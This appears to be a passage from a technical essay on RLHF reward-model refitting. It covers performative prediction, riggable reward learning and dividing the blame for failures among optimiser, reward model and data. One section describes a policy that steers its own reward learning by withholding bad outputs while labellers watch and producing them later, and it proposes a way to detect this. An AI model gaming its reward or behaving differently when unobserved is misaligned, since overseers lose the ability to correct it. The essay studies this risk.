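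As λ grows, the log-probability of an output under π_λ changes at a rate equal to the output's score minus the policy's current average score. An output becomes more common while its score is above that average and rarer while it is below. The average rises during training, so an output can become more common at first and rarer later.

Adding an excellent output, E, to the example shows the difference between the two kinds of error. E has a true reward of 3 and makes up 1% of the starting policy's outputs, which reduces A's share to 89%. The first reward model gives E a score of −2. As before, developers label 100 outputs, refit the reward model and train from the starting policy to λ = 2. One labelled E is enough to correct its score.

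| Labels collected at | Chance of seeing C | Chance of seeing E | Expected true reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 10% | 63% | −1.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 50% | 29% | −0.6 |
| λ = 1 | 99% | 11% | 0.6 |
| λ = 2 | almost 100% | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| half at λ = 0, half at λ = 1 | 90% | 43% | 0.9 |

Training makes C easier to find and E harder to find. Labelling a mix of outputs from two policies gives the best result here and requires no more labels than the other options. This is another reason to collect comparisons from several checkpoints, as Bai and colleagues did. Keeping old labels would also preserve any information developers had already collected about E.

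Developers tend to find and correct the error on C, because if they miss it in one round, the next policy produces C most of the time and people soon see it. But if they correct the error on C and miss the one on E, the next policy produces E only about once in 8,900 outputs. Nearly everything else it produces has the correct score, so a test on the policy's own outputs would find almost no error. The policy's true reward is 0.45, but it would have been 2.27 if the reward model had also been right about E.

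The influence of earlier policies on the reward model also affects how often developers should collect new labels. Casper and colleagues warn that collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, and they cite McKinney and colleagues on the danger of waiting too long. The HalfCheetah results don't clearly support the second warning, because samplers that trained for longer between batches earned more true reward. The damage appeared only when a new policy was trained with the finished reward model.

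A good output can also stay hidden without a low score, simply because the starting policy hardly ever produces it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a result of this kind for online direct preference optimisation, where people compare outputs from the current policy and developers train the policy on their choices. For some starting policies, there is a fixed chance that the method fails to find a nearly optimal policy in any round up to

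$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds. With β = 0.1 it is fewer than two, so the theorem is only alarming when the penalty is weak. It also describes a worst case, and a typical language model may give useful outputs much more probability than the starting policy in the proof does.

The paper's remedy is to encourage the policy to try outputs beyond those it already favours. According to the summary in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the amount of data this requires depends on a best-case measure of coverage rather than on the starting policy's coverage, which may be poor. Sampling more from the current policy doesn't have this advantage.

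### From simulated robots to language models

McKinney and colleagues are cautious about applying their results more widely. The true reward in HalfCheetah is nearly a linear function of the robot's observations and actions, and they don't know whether the failures in more complex tasks have the same cause. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training might not help at a larger scale.

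The reward in HalfCheetah is nearly linear, and a neural network can easily represent it, so misspecification is unlikely to explain the failures there. Rewards for text are much harder to learn, so reward models have more ways to be wrong about outputs that few labels cover.

In HalfCheetah, the reward model had too little data on beginners. This problem should be less serious for language tasks. The HalfCheetah relearners began with random movements, but a new language policy usually begins as a fine-tuned model that already writes fluent text. If the developers have kept the first round of labels, the reward model also has some data on outputs like these.

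Wolf and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. In their runs that went back to the starting policy, each refitted reward model trained a policy that had not developed alongside it, much like a relearner. The policies still improved over the rounds. They did not vary how long policies trained between rounds while keeping the number of labels fixed, so they did not test the main HalfCheetah result.

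Language models show the same contrast between frozen and updated reward models that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari. *Cooper* (2025) reports that, in training on mathematics problems, a frozen reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With a reward model that learned alongside the policy, average scores stayed at around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The policy with the frozen reward model had also reached 58% before its accuracy fell, so the updates seem to have prevented a decline more than they raised the peak. The comparison doesn't show whether the updated reward model could train a new policy from scratch.

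The control experiments are probably most relevant when developers use an existing reward model to train a different language model. The new policy may begin with outputs that neither the original starting policy nor its successors produced. In the RewardBench 2 experiments described earlier, even reward models with high benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model. Those experiments didn't isolate the effect of the labels' history, so other differences between the models may have contributed. Researchers could isolate it by training reward models with the same architecture on equal numbers of labelled comparisons, with each model's comparisons drawn from the outputs of a policy with a different training history. They could then use each reward model to train the same new policy.

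## Whether the loop forgets its starting point

Two developers who pause at different points to collect labels can end up with different reward models. If both continue the loop, the difference may fade or last. To find out which, we can treat a whole round as a map, F, from the reward model's parameters θ to the parameters we get after training a policy on the model's scores, collecting labels on that policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. If every round trains from the same starting policy, optimises exactly and uses only the newest labels, θ is all that passes from one round to the next. The loop then forgets its history if applying F repeatedly brings different values of θ together.

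### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study maps of this kind. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once someone uses a model with parameters θ. Refitting in rounds is then

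$$\theta_{k+1}=F(\theta_k)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where ℓ is the loss on one data point z. In RLHF, D(θ) consists of labelled pairs from the policy trained on r̂_θ.

A *stable point* is a θ that refitting leaves unchanged. A *performative optimum* is a θ that has the lowest loss when each θ is scored on the data it brings about. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose the forecast chance of heads is 50% + θ, and the forecast affects the coin, making the true chance 70% + 0.2θ. Refitting settles at a forecast of 75%, which equals the true chance. But a forecast of 83% has a lower mean squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the true chance is then only 77%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Neither definition involves true reward, so a reward model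 could be stable or even optimal and still train a bad policy.

Their main theorem needs three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If θ moves by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε, measured in Wasserstein distance.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss in any direction of θ, and it must be positive.
- B limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when θ or the data change. (The paper calls it β, which here is the weight of the KL penalty.)

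For any two starting points θ and θ′,

$$\|F(\theta)-F(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon B}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

If ε < γ/B, every round shrinks the difference between two histories by at least a fixed factor, and refitting converges to a unique stable point. If that factor is one half, less than 0.1% of the initial difference remains after ten rounds. Refitting comes within a distance δ of the stable point in at most log(D/δ)/(1 − εB/γ) rounds, where D is the initial distance. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every performative optimum lies within 2Lε/γ of every stable point.

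None of the three conditions is dispensable. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which refitting never converges when any one of them fails.

### One loop that settles and one that does not

The earlier example with summary lengths shows both outcomes. The starting policy averages 20 words, true reward peaks at 50, and the reward model is a straight line. With lengths in tens of words, training on a slope of θ gives a mean of 2 + λθ, and the best slope for a mean of μ is 1 − μ/5. One round is therefore

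$$\theta_{k+1}=0.6-\frac{\lambda}{5}\,\theta_k$$

and it multiplies any difference between two histories by −λ/5. The table gives the mean length in words after each round.

| Round | λ = 2.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 50 | 56 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 31 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| Later rounds | settles at 30 | alternates | swings grow |

All three columns use the same data and labellers. They differ only in optimisation strength, which determines whether the loop's outcome depends on its starting point.

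At λ = 2.5, the loop's resting length depends on the starting policy, because the KL penalty ties every round to that policy, but it does not depend on the first reward model. If the starting policy averaged 40 words, the resting length would be 43 words instead of 30. If developers move the KL reference after every round, as in the earlier version of this example, the length settles at the ideal 50 words wherever it began, provided λ is below 10.

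Among bell curves with this spread, the one centred on the resting length of 30 words maximises true reward minus the KL penalty. So the loop settles where developers would have ended up by optimising the true reward directly, even though a straight line cannot represent that reward.

Keeping old labels can also make a loop settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that refitting on data from both earlier and current rounds converges for a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest data alone. If the line is fitted to equal numbers of labels from the last two policies, the threshold in this example doubles from λ = 5 to λ = 10. At λ = 5, the length goes from 50 words to 35, 27.5 and 39 before eventually settling at 35. This is a reason to pool comparisons, besides the larger dataset.

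### When history lasts

Whether a real reward model meets Perdomo and colleagues' conditions is doubtful, and strong optimisation makes it less likely. For the exact policies π_λ, changing one parameter θ_j of the reward model changes the average of any property g of the outputs at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\,\mathbb E_\pi[g]=\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\!\left(g,\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial\theta_j}\right)$$

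For a given policy, the sensitivity of the data is therefore proportional to λ.

Low curvature in the loss can also make the fit unstable. On a pair whose scores differ by z, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 for equal scores and 0.007 for a difference of 5. The curvature is zero in any direction of θ that does not affect the difference. When training makes a policy's outputs more alike, its pairs constrain fewer directions, and small changes in the labels can change the fit a lot. A penalty on large parameters restores some curvature but also biases the fit.

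For neural networks, the loss is not even convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits reward models because two networks that assign the same scores train the same policy.

When the conditions fail, a loop can have several stable points, and which one it reaches depends on its history. Suppose that people like summaries to be either terse or thorough. The starting policy averages 60 words. If u is a summary's length minus 60, in tens of words, the true reward is 1.5u² − u⁴/8. The reward model is again a line, the policy's lengths still have a standard deviation of 10 words, and λ is 1. Each round then changes the reward model's slope from θ to 1.5θ − 0.5θ³. A slope of exactly 0 would stay at 0, but any other small slope grows in magnitude. If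 the first slope is 0.1, the policy's average length is close to 70 words by about the eighth round, and if it is −0.1, the average approaches 50.

With unlimited labels from the starting policy, the first slope would be 0, so sampling error in the first batch decides the outcome. Later batches would not reverse it, however large they were. The two outcomes are equally good here, but if 0.1u is added to the true reward, its mean is 1.95 for the longer summaries and 1.54 for the shorter ones, and both outcomes remain stable.

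A loop can also be slow to forget its starting point because labels are scarce. In the earlier example where refitting corrects C but misses E, an excellent output, the next policy produces E only about once in 8,900 outputs. If developers label 100 outputs per round, they would wait 89 rounds on average to see E, and until then each refit would return the same scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in practice people stop refitting once the updates fall below some threshold. Under that rule, developers would stop here while the reward model still scored E wrongly. The plateau that Wolf and colleagues found after three rounds could likewise be a stable point or just a long wait for a rare output to be labelled.

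### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to sequences of actions, such as the tokens a language model produces. In this framework, a policy can change both the rewards and the transitions between states, and it is stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. Repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to the policy and the objective includes enough regularisation. When a language model answers a single prompt, only the rewards can change, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. In a conversation, the user's replies may change too.

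Regularisation is needed because, without it, a small change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses when this happens. A small change in the reward always causes a proportionately small change in the value of each action, so an action that is clearly best remains best. But if several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only optimal choice. A policy that had divided its probability equally between m tied actions then moves (m − 1)/m of it to that action. Rewards for a correct final answer make ties common, since many different solutions earn the same reward.

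With such a jump, there may be no value of θ that refitting leaves unchanged. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, every outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½, so the best fit is θ = 0. Every outcome is then 1, because θ is below ½, so the next best fit is θ = 1. Refitting therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Adding a bonus for entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability, removes the jump. Xu proves that the optimal policy then changes by at most

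$$\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\delta)}\,\max|R_1-R_2|$$

when the reward changes from R₁ to R₂. Here α is the weight of the bonus and δ is the discount factor for later rewards. The change in policy is in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. Xu describes the KL penalty mainly as a tie-breaker in favour of the base model. But if we treat a whole output as one action, the formula for π_λ gives the same kind of guarantee, with a limit of λ/2 times the largest change in score.

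The guarantee weakens as λ grows. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the starting policy, and the first scores 0.001 more than the second. At λ = 10, the first gets 50.25% of their combined probability. At λ = 10,000, which corresponds to the KL weight in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, it would get 99.995%, and reducing the score difference by 0.002 would reverse the two outputs' shares. Their runs stopped long before this optimum, so early stopping probably did more to prevent jumps than the penalty.

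Xu also reports an experiment in which three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality, supplied the rewards for training a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large differences on several benchmarks, as did leaving out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. This fits the theory, but Xu does not say how much the modification changed the scores, and the comparison does not separate its effect from ordinary variation between training runs. Xu notes elsewhere that noise in the optimiser can itself push a fragile policy from one strategy to another.

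### Fitting a reward model for the policy it will produce

Ordinary refitting treats the latest policy's outputs as given. PARL, a framework that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead takes into account that new reward parameters will lead to a new policy. It does so with two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(\hat r_\theta)\big]\qquad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

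The outer problem fits the reward model to labelled pairs, and the inner one says which policy those pairs come from. Since θ now appears in two places, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\ell\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\ell\;\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\big]$$

Ordinary refitting uses the first term and drops the second. For the exact policies π_λ, the second term equals λ Cov(ℓ, ∇r̂(y₁) + ∇r̂(y₂)). Gradient descent on this term lowers the scores of outputs that tend to appear in high-loss pairs, so the next policy produces fewer of them. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, a reward model is stable when the first term is zero, while a performative optimum requires the sum of both terms to be zero.

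This can be useful, because a high loss often means the reward model is wrong about an output. But the loss is also high when people disagree about a pair, and then the extra term can make an accurate reward model less accurate. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two outputs, equally likely at the start, with true rewards of 0 and 1. Ordinary refitting with unlimited labels finds the correct difference of 1, while the two-level objective gives a difference of about 0.8. A policy trained on the smaller difference produces the two outputs more evenly, so fewer pairs consist of two copies of the same output, for which the label is random. This lowers the reward model's loss, but the policy produces the better output 69% of the time instead of 73%.

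Nested problems take a lot of computation to solve, because every change to the reward model requires training a new policy. SAIL, which Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using the identity behind direct preference optimisation. Rearranging the formula for π_λ gives an output's score as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this for r̂ leaves a single problem in which the policy's parameters are the only unknowns. The inner problem does not have to be solved separately, because every policy is optimal for the reward that its own probabilities define. The gradient keeps both terms, and without the second the method would be ordinary direct preference optimisation on newly generated outputs.

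*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends SAIL from pairs to ranked lists and allows for errors in the rankings. Wu, Qian and colleagues also ran the original SAIL for comparison. A frozen reward model ranked the policy's responses during training. In the table, the same reward model compares each trained policy with the fine-tuned model that training started from, and GPT-4 compares the policy with the preferred responses in the dataset.

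| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, reward model | Qwen3-0.6B, GPT-4 | Qwen3-8B, reward model | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 50.0% | 5.9% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| SAIL | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| Robust version, lists of four | 64.1% | 10.5% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

SAIL's gains are clear when measured by the reward model that guided it but almost disappear when measured by the outside judge, at least with the larger policy. The robust version scores better on both measures, though the last row shows the best setting for each policy and the table has no error bars. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of the extra gradient term, because all the trained policies used it.

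The extra term also doesn't make the result independent of the starting point. On a fixed dataset, and for a simple class of policies, Wu and colleagues' objective is convex, so their method approaches the best possible value from any starting point. When the lists come from the policy, the objective is no longer convex. Wu and colleagues can prove only that the method approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, and there may be many such points.

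### Learning processes that a policy can steer

In the two-level objective, the score for a reward fit depends on which outputs the policy produces. An agent's score could similarly depend on which reward function it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it.

Their formal setting has an unknown environment and a learning process that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history is complete. They define two properties:

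- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the correct reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it.
- It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over what the agent might observe, is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

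The running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is the right career. The learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the parents would answer.

| What the parents would say | Kind of learning process |
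|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of banker and doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers banker or doctor with equal chances, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, for certain | Riggable |

In the last case the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 whatever the right career is, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead an agent to pick an option that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn, though the reward functions may first have to be relabelled.

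They also trained agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. They took the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking and went straight for the money. Its reward function therefore stayed an even mixture of the two careers. It earned 4.9 by that mixture but −0.1 by the correct reward function. In the unriggable but influenceable case, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

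Whether the RLHF loop is riggable depends on how the reward model learns. If the reward model were a Bayesian learner whose family of reward functions contained the true one, and labellers' judgements did not depend on earlier outputs, the policy's outputs would affect how much the learner finds out but not what it expects to find. The process would then be uninfluenceable. A misspecified reward model lacks this guarantee. In the first length example, the fitted slope depends on which policy's summaries people label, however many labels there are. The policy therefore changes the expected reward function, which makes the process riggable.

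Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The obvious counterpart in RLHF is to fit the reward model only to the starting policy's outputs, but this leaves the shift error that refitting was meant to remove. If the reward model is misspecified, developers cannot keep fitting it to the policy's current outputs without letting the policy move the target.

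### Drift without an aim

A riggable process makes steering possible, but it doesn't by itself train the policy to steer. In the usual loop, the policy maximises the current reward model's score, and the gradient contains no term for how its outputs will affect the next reward model. When the summaries in the length example swing between 20 and 50 words, each policy changes its successor's reward function, but nothing in its training favours one successor over another. Training could reward steering for the agents in the grid because it counted the reward under whichever function they ended up learning.

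Developers could create the same incentive by accident. If they refit the reward model on a policy's outputs and then use it to score those same outputs, outputs that make the refitted model more lenient receive higher rewards. Selection can have a similar effect. If a team runs the loop ten times and keeps the run with the highest final score, it favours histories that produced a lenient reward model, even though no policy was trained to produce one.

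Drift and steering also lead to different behaviour. A policy that pursues its current score produces C, the bad output that the reward model overrates, so labellers see it. A policy that steered its reward learning would withhold C during labelling and produce it afterwards, accepting a lower score at first to keep a high one later. A low score during labelling is weak evidence of steering by itself, because imperfect training could also explain it. Developers would learn more by comparing the policy's outputs on the same prompts when it can tell that labellers will see them and when it can tell that they won't.

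## Dividing the blame between optimiser, reward model and data

When a policy scores well but behaves badly, developers want to know how much of the failure came from optimising too hard, how much from a poor reward model and how much from poor data. An answer in three shares is a static decomposition. If V is the final policy's mean true reward, it claims that

$$V_{\text{repaired}}-V_{\text{actual}}=s_{\text{optimiser}}+s_{\text{reward model}}+s_{\text{data}}$$

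where V_repaired is what the developers would have got with all three components in order. Each share belongs to one component, whatever state the other two are in.

Dividing the blame between optimiser, reward model and data assumes that their effects add up, so that a better reward model brings the same gain under weak and strong optimisation. It also assumes that developers can change one component without changing the others. The effects don't add up even when the reward model is frozen, and when it is refitted, the components can't be changed separately either.

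Theorists often split an error into a sum of terms, but even a correct sum may not divide the blame between optimiser, reward model and data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has separate terms for sampling, reward shift and clipping the KL penalty. But its analysis of sampling error uses an interval of length 1 + 2βτ, where τ is the clipping threshold, so changing the optimiser's settings also changes the sampling term. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) has a term for optimisation error, but defines it as the gap in performance between the policy and a stationary point of the training objective, which itself depends on the data.

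Casper and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they sorted the problems of RLHF into those of feedback, the reward model and the policy. They had to add another class for problems that arise from training the reward model and the policy jointly. They also note that developers rarely know the true reward, so they usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and evaluating the policy's outputs. The evaluation therefore depends partly on the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute.

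### Two repairs and four outcomes

The earlier example with three outputs shows how the effects are not additive. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is rare and bad, but the reward model scores C 4 instead of −5. Suppose developers trained the policy to λ = 2 on these scores. They could have corrected C's score, optimised more weakly, or done both. The table gives the mean true reward in each case.

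| | Faulty scores | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | −3.073 | 0.448 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.153 |

Going from the worst case to weak optimisation with correct scores gains 3.226. The credit for each repair depends on which one comes first:

| Order of repairs | Credit for correct scores | Credit for weaker optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, then optimisation | 3.521 | −0.295 |
| Optimisation, then scores | 0.035 | 3.191 |

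Both rows are correct, and each adds up to 3.226. In the first row, the reward model accounts for the whole problem, and weaker optimisation makes things slightly worse. In the second, the optimiser accounts for 99% of the problem.

The difference between the rows is the interaction between the two repairs. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, explains how to measure it from the four outcomes. If Y(a, b) is the outcome with or without each repair (1 or 0), the interaction is

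$$Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)$$

which is −3.486 here. Made separately, the repairs would gain 3.521 and 3.191, or 6.712 in total. Made together they gain only 3.226, because each one already gets rid of nearly all the C's and leaves the other little to do. The interaction is larger than the whole gain, so dividing the gain into two shares mostly means deciding what to do with the interaction.

Doubling every score has the same effect on π_λ as doubling λ, so someone who saw only the starting and final policies could not tell whether the developers had optimised too hard or the reward model had exaggerated the differences. The damage requires both faults, because the faulty scores have no effect at λ = 0, and stronger optimisation never lowers true reward when the scores are correct.

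Some interactions disappear when researchers measure the outcome on another scale. Bulbulia gives an example in which a treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both differences are 5, but the ratios are 2 and 1.33. Changing the scale can't remove the interaction here, because weaker optimisation raises true reward when the scores are faulty and lowers it when they are correct. Any rescaling that keeps better outcomes above worse ones preserves both directions.

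### Averaging over the orders

A common way to avoid choosing an order is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages the credit for each repair over all possible orders. Correct scores then get (3.521 + 0.035)/2 = 1.778 and weaker optimisation gets (3.191 − 0.295)/2 = 1.448. These shares sum to 3.226 and treat the two repairs alike, because each share includes half of the interaction.

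But no repair gains 1.778 or 1.448 in any of the four cases. The average also hides the fact that weaker optimisation helps in some cases and hurts in others. A developer who had already corrected the scores and relied on the average gain of 1.448 from weaker optimisation would lower λ and lose 0.295.

The shares also depend on how many causes one counts. Suppose that correcting C's score takes both labels on C and a reward model flexible enough to use them, and that either one without the other leaves the score at 4. There are now three repairs, one for each of the usual suspects, and six possible orders. The Shapley shares are:

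| Causes counted | Optimiser | Reward model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: optimiser and scores | 1.448 | 1.778 (both together) | |
| Three: optimiser, reward model and data | 2.029 | 0.599 | 0.599 |

The optimiser's share rises from 45% to 63%, taking it from the smaller cause to the largest, even though the policies, scores and outcomes are the same in both rows. Two teams splitting the cost of a failure could defensibly use the Shapley value, but they would first have to agree on how many causes there were.

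### When the policy supplies the data

With a frozen reward model, people label the data before policy training begins, so the data don't depend on the optimiser. When developers refit the reward model after a round of policy training, the new labels cover outputs from that round's policy, so the data depend partly on that round's optimiser and reward model.

In the example, suppose developers train the policy on the faulty scores in round one, have people label 100 of its outputs, refit the reward model, and train again from the starting policy. As before, one labelled instance of C is enough to correct C's score.

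| Strength in round one | Strength in round two | True reward after round one | Expected true reward after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | 0.12 | −1.31 |
| λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 | −3.07 | 0.15 |
| λ = 2 | λ = 2 | −3.07 | 0.45 |

Someone investigating after round one would blame strong optimisation for a loss of 3.19. If round two also used λ = 2, someone investigating after round two would credit the same decision with a gain of 1.76. The worst first round leads to the best final result because the overoptimised policy produced the C's that people needed to see.

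Blame is even harder to divide in the second row, where half of the runs end at −3.07 because no C was among the labelled outputs. In those runs the optimisation was strong, the reward model overrated C, and the labelled data lacked C because the first round had optimised so gently. Blaming the data for the missing labels and the optimiser for the gentle first round would count the same cause twice.

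The effect of a single training sample also depends on when it is measured. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of removing a sample from the training of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Some samples that stabilised the lander looked harmful in the short term but helped in the long run.

### Two routes from one round to the next

If round two continues from round one's policy instead of starting again, the strength of round one can affect the result through both the policy that enters round two and the labels that people provide. In causal inference, this is called mediation, where a treatment works partly by changing another variable, the mediator. The natural direct effect is the treatment's effect when the mediator is held at the value it would have had without the treatment.

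Bulbulia explains that nobody can observe this in a person, because the person would have to receive the treatment while their mediator stayed at its untreated value. This is easier for developers, who can save the policies and labels from two runs and combine them. The next table shows these combinations for the example, with λ = 1 in round two and round one's policy as the KL reference.

| Policy that enters round two | Labels on outputs at λ = 0.5 | Labels on outputs at λ = 2 |
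|---|---|---|
| Trained to λ = 0.5 | −0.286 | 0.330 |
| Trained to λ = 2 | −2.128 | 0.649 |

Strong optimisation in round one raises the expected final reward from −0.286 to 0.649, a gain of 0.935. If the labels are kept as the weakly optimised policy would have supplied them, the direct effect of strong optimisation is a loss of 1.842. Switching to the labels from the strongly optimised policy then adds 2.777. If those labels are used throughout, the direct effect is a gain of 0.319.

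The reason is that half the label sets from the weakly optimised policy contain no C. If C still has its inflated score, a policy that already produces C often will soon produce almost nothing else. If labels have corrected the score, the same policy quickly drops C and keeps what it learned about B. Even a clear question about one route therefore has two answers, depending on the labels, so developers have to say which labels they are holding fixed.

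### Treatments that change over time

Medical researchers have dealt with this kind of feedback for decades. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes a standard case, HIV treatment. Before 2016, patients began antiretroviral therapy only when their CD4 count, a measure of the immune system, fell below a threshold. Successful therapy then raised the same count that had determined when treatment began.

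*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) shows that standard analyses of such data may be biased whether or not they adjust for the count. Sicker patients are more likely to get the drug, so ignoring the count can make the drug look harmful. But early treatment helps partly through its effect on the count, so comparing only patients with the same later count can hide some of the benefit.

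James Robins had described the problem in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to whatever harmed them, while healthy workers stay and accumulate more. Standard methods can therefore underestimate the harm. Robins used his method to reanalyse the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, and found an adverse effect that the standard methods had missed.

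The refitting loop has the same structure. The optimisation strength in each round corresponds to the drug, and the policy's quality when developers test it between rounds corresponds to the CD4 count. Strong optimisation can lower that quality, and developers who see the drop usually optimise more gently or stop the run. If a company compares its past runs to find out whether long training does harm, long training will look safer than it is, because the long runs will mostly be those that looked healthy throughout. If the company compares only runs with the same quality after round one, its estimate will leave out any harm that round one did by lowering that quality.

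Robins and colleagues' remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received, given the patient's history. For training runs, this means that if 20% of troubled runs got strong optimisation, each of those runs would count five times. The method requires a record of everything that influenced both the developers' decisions and the result. It also requires some troubled runs with strong optimisation and some with weak, so it can't be used if developers always weaken the optimisation after a bad test.

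*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) uses this causal framework to define the influence of a single training observation. Treating the optimiser, the reward model and the data as treatments that vary over time is a looser analogy, but it explains why even many past runs may not reveal which component was at fault.

### Replaying the data or collecting them again

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes online reinforcement learning as a circular dependency between data and model. Existing methods for tracing a result back to its training data cannot handle this circularity. Rege's paper makes the difficulty precise by separating two questions about how a change to past training would affect the final model. In replay, the changed learner receives the same later data as the original learner, while in recollection it gathers its own. The two questions have the same answer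 on average if later data don't depend on the learner.

Otherwise their answers differ by a correction for the change in future data, and this correction can reverse the sign. In the last table, strong optimisation in round one looks harmful (−1.842) when we replay round two with the labels from the weakly optimised policy, but helpful (+0.935) when we collect new labels.

Rege proves that a reversal can also occur in a *bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. (The paper's informal explanation is that a payoff of zero pushes the learner towards the better option. Under the update rule that the paper gives, a payoff of zero changes nothing, so the reversal has to start from a different payoff.)

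Another theorem in the paper shows that records alone cannot always settle the matter. Even if we know how likely every possible sequence of later data was, and how the changed learner would have responded to each, the answer under recollection can differ between two environments for which all of this is the same. This is because none of it shows how the learner's change would have altered the data.

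Importance weighting can use existing records to recover the answer that re-collecting the data would give, if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions. RLHF meets this condition if the prompts are fixed and the labellers' answers depend only on the outputs they see. A deployed chatbot doesn't meet it if users ask different questions as the model changes. Even when the condition holds, the weights can again be too extreme to use on long texts.

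In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask which stage of a model's development was responsible for its behaviour. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the model's actual performance and what it would have been without that stage's updates. To avoid retraining the model, they estimate each update's effect with a linear approximation, carry that effect forward through the later steps, and add up the estimates for each stage.

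The estimates add up only because the approximation leaves out interactions. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by

$$\frac{L_\gamma D_S^2}{2}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda (K-k_S)}$$

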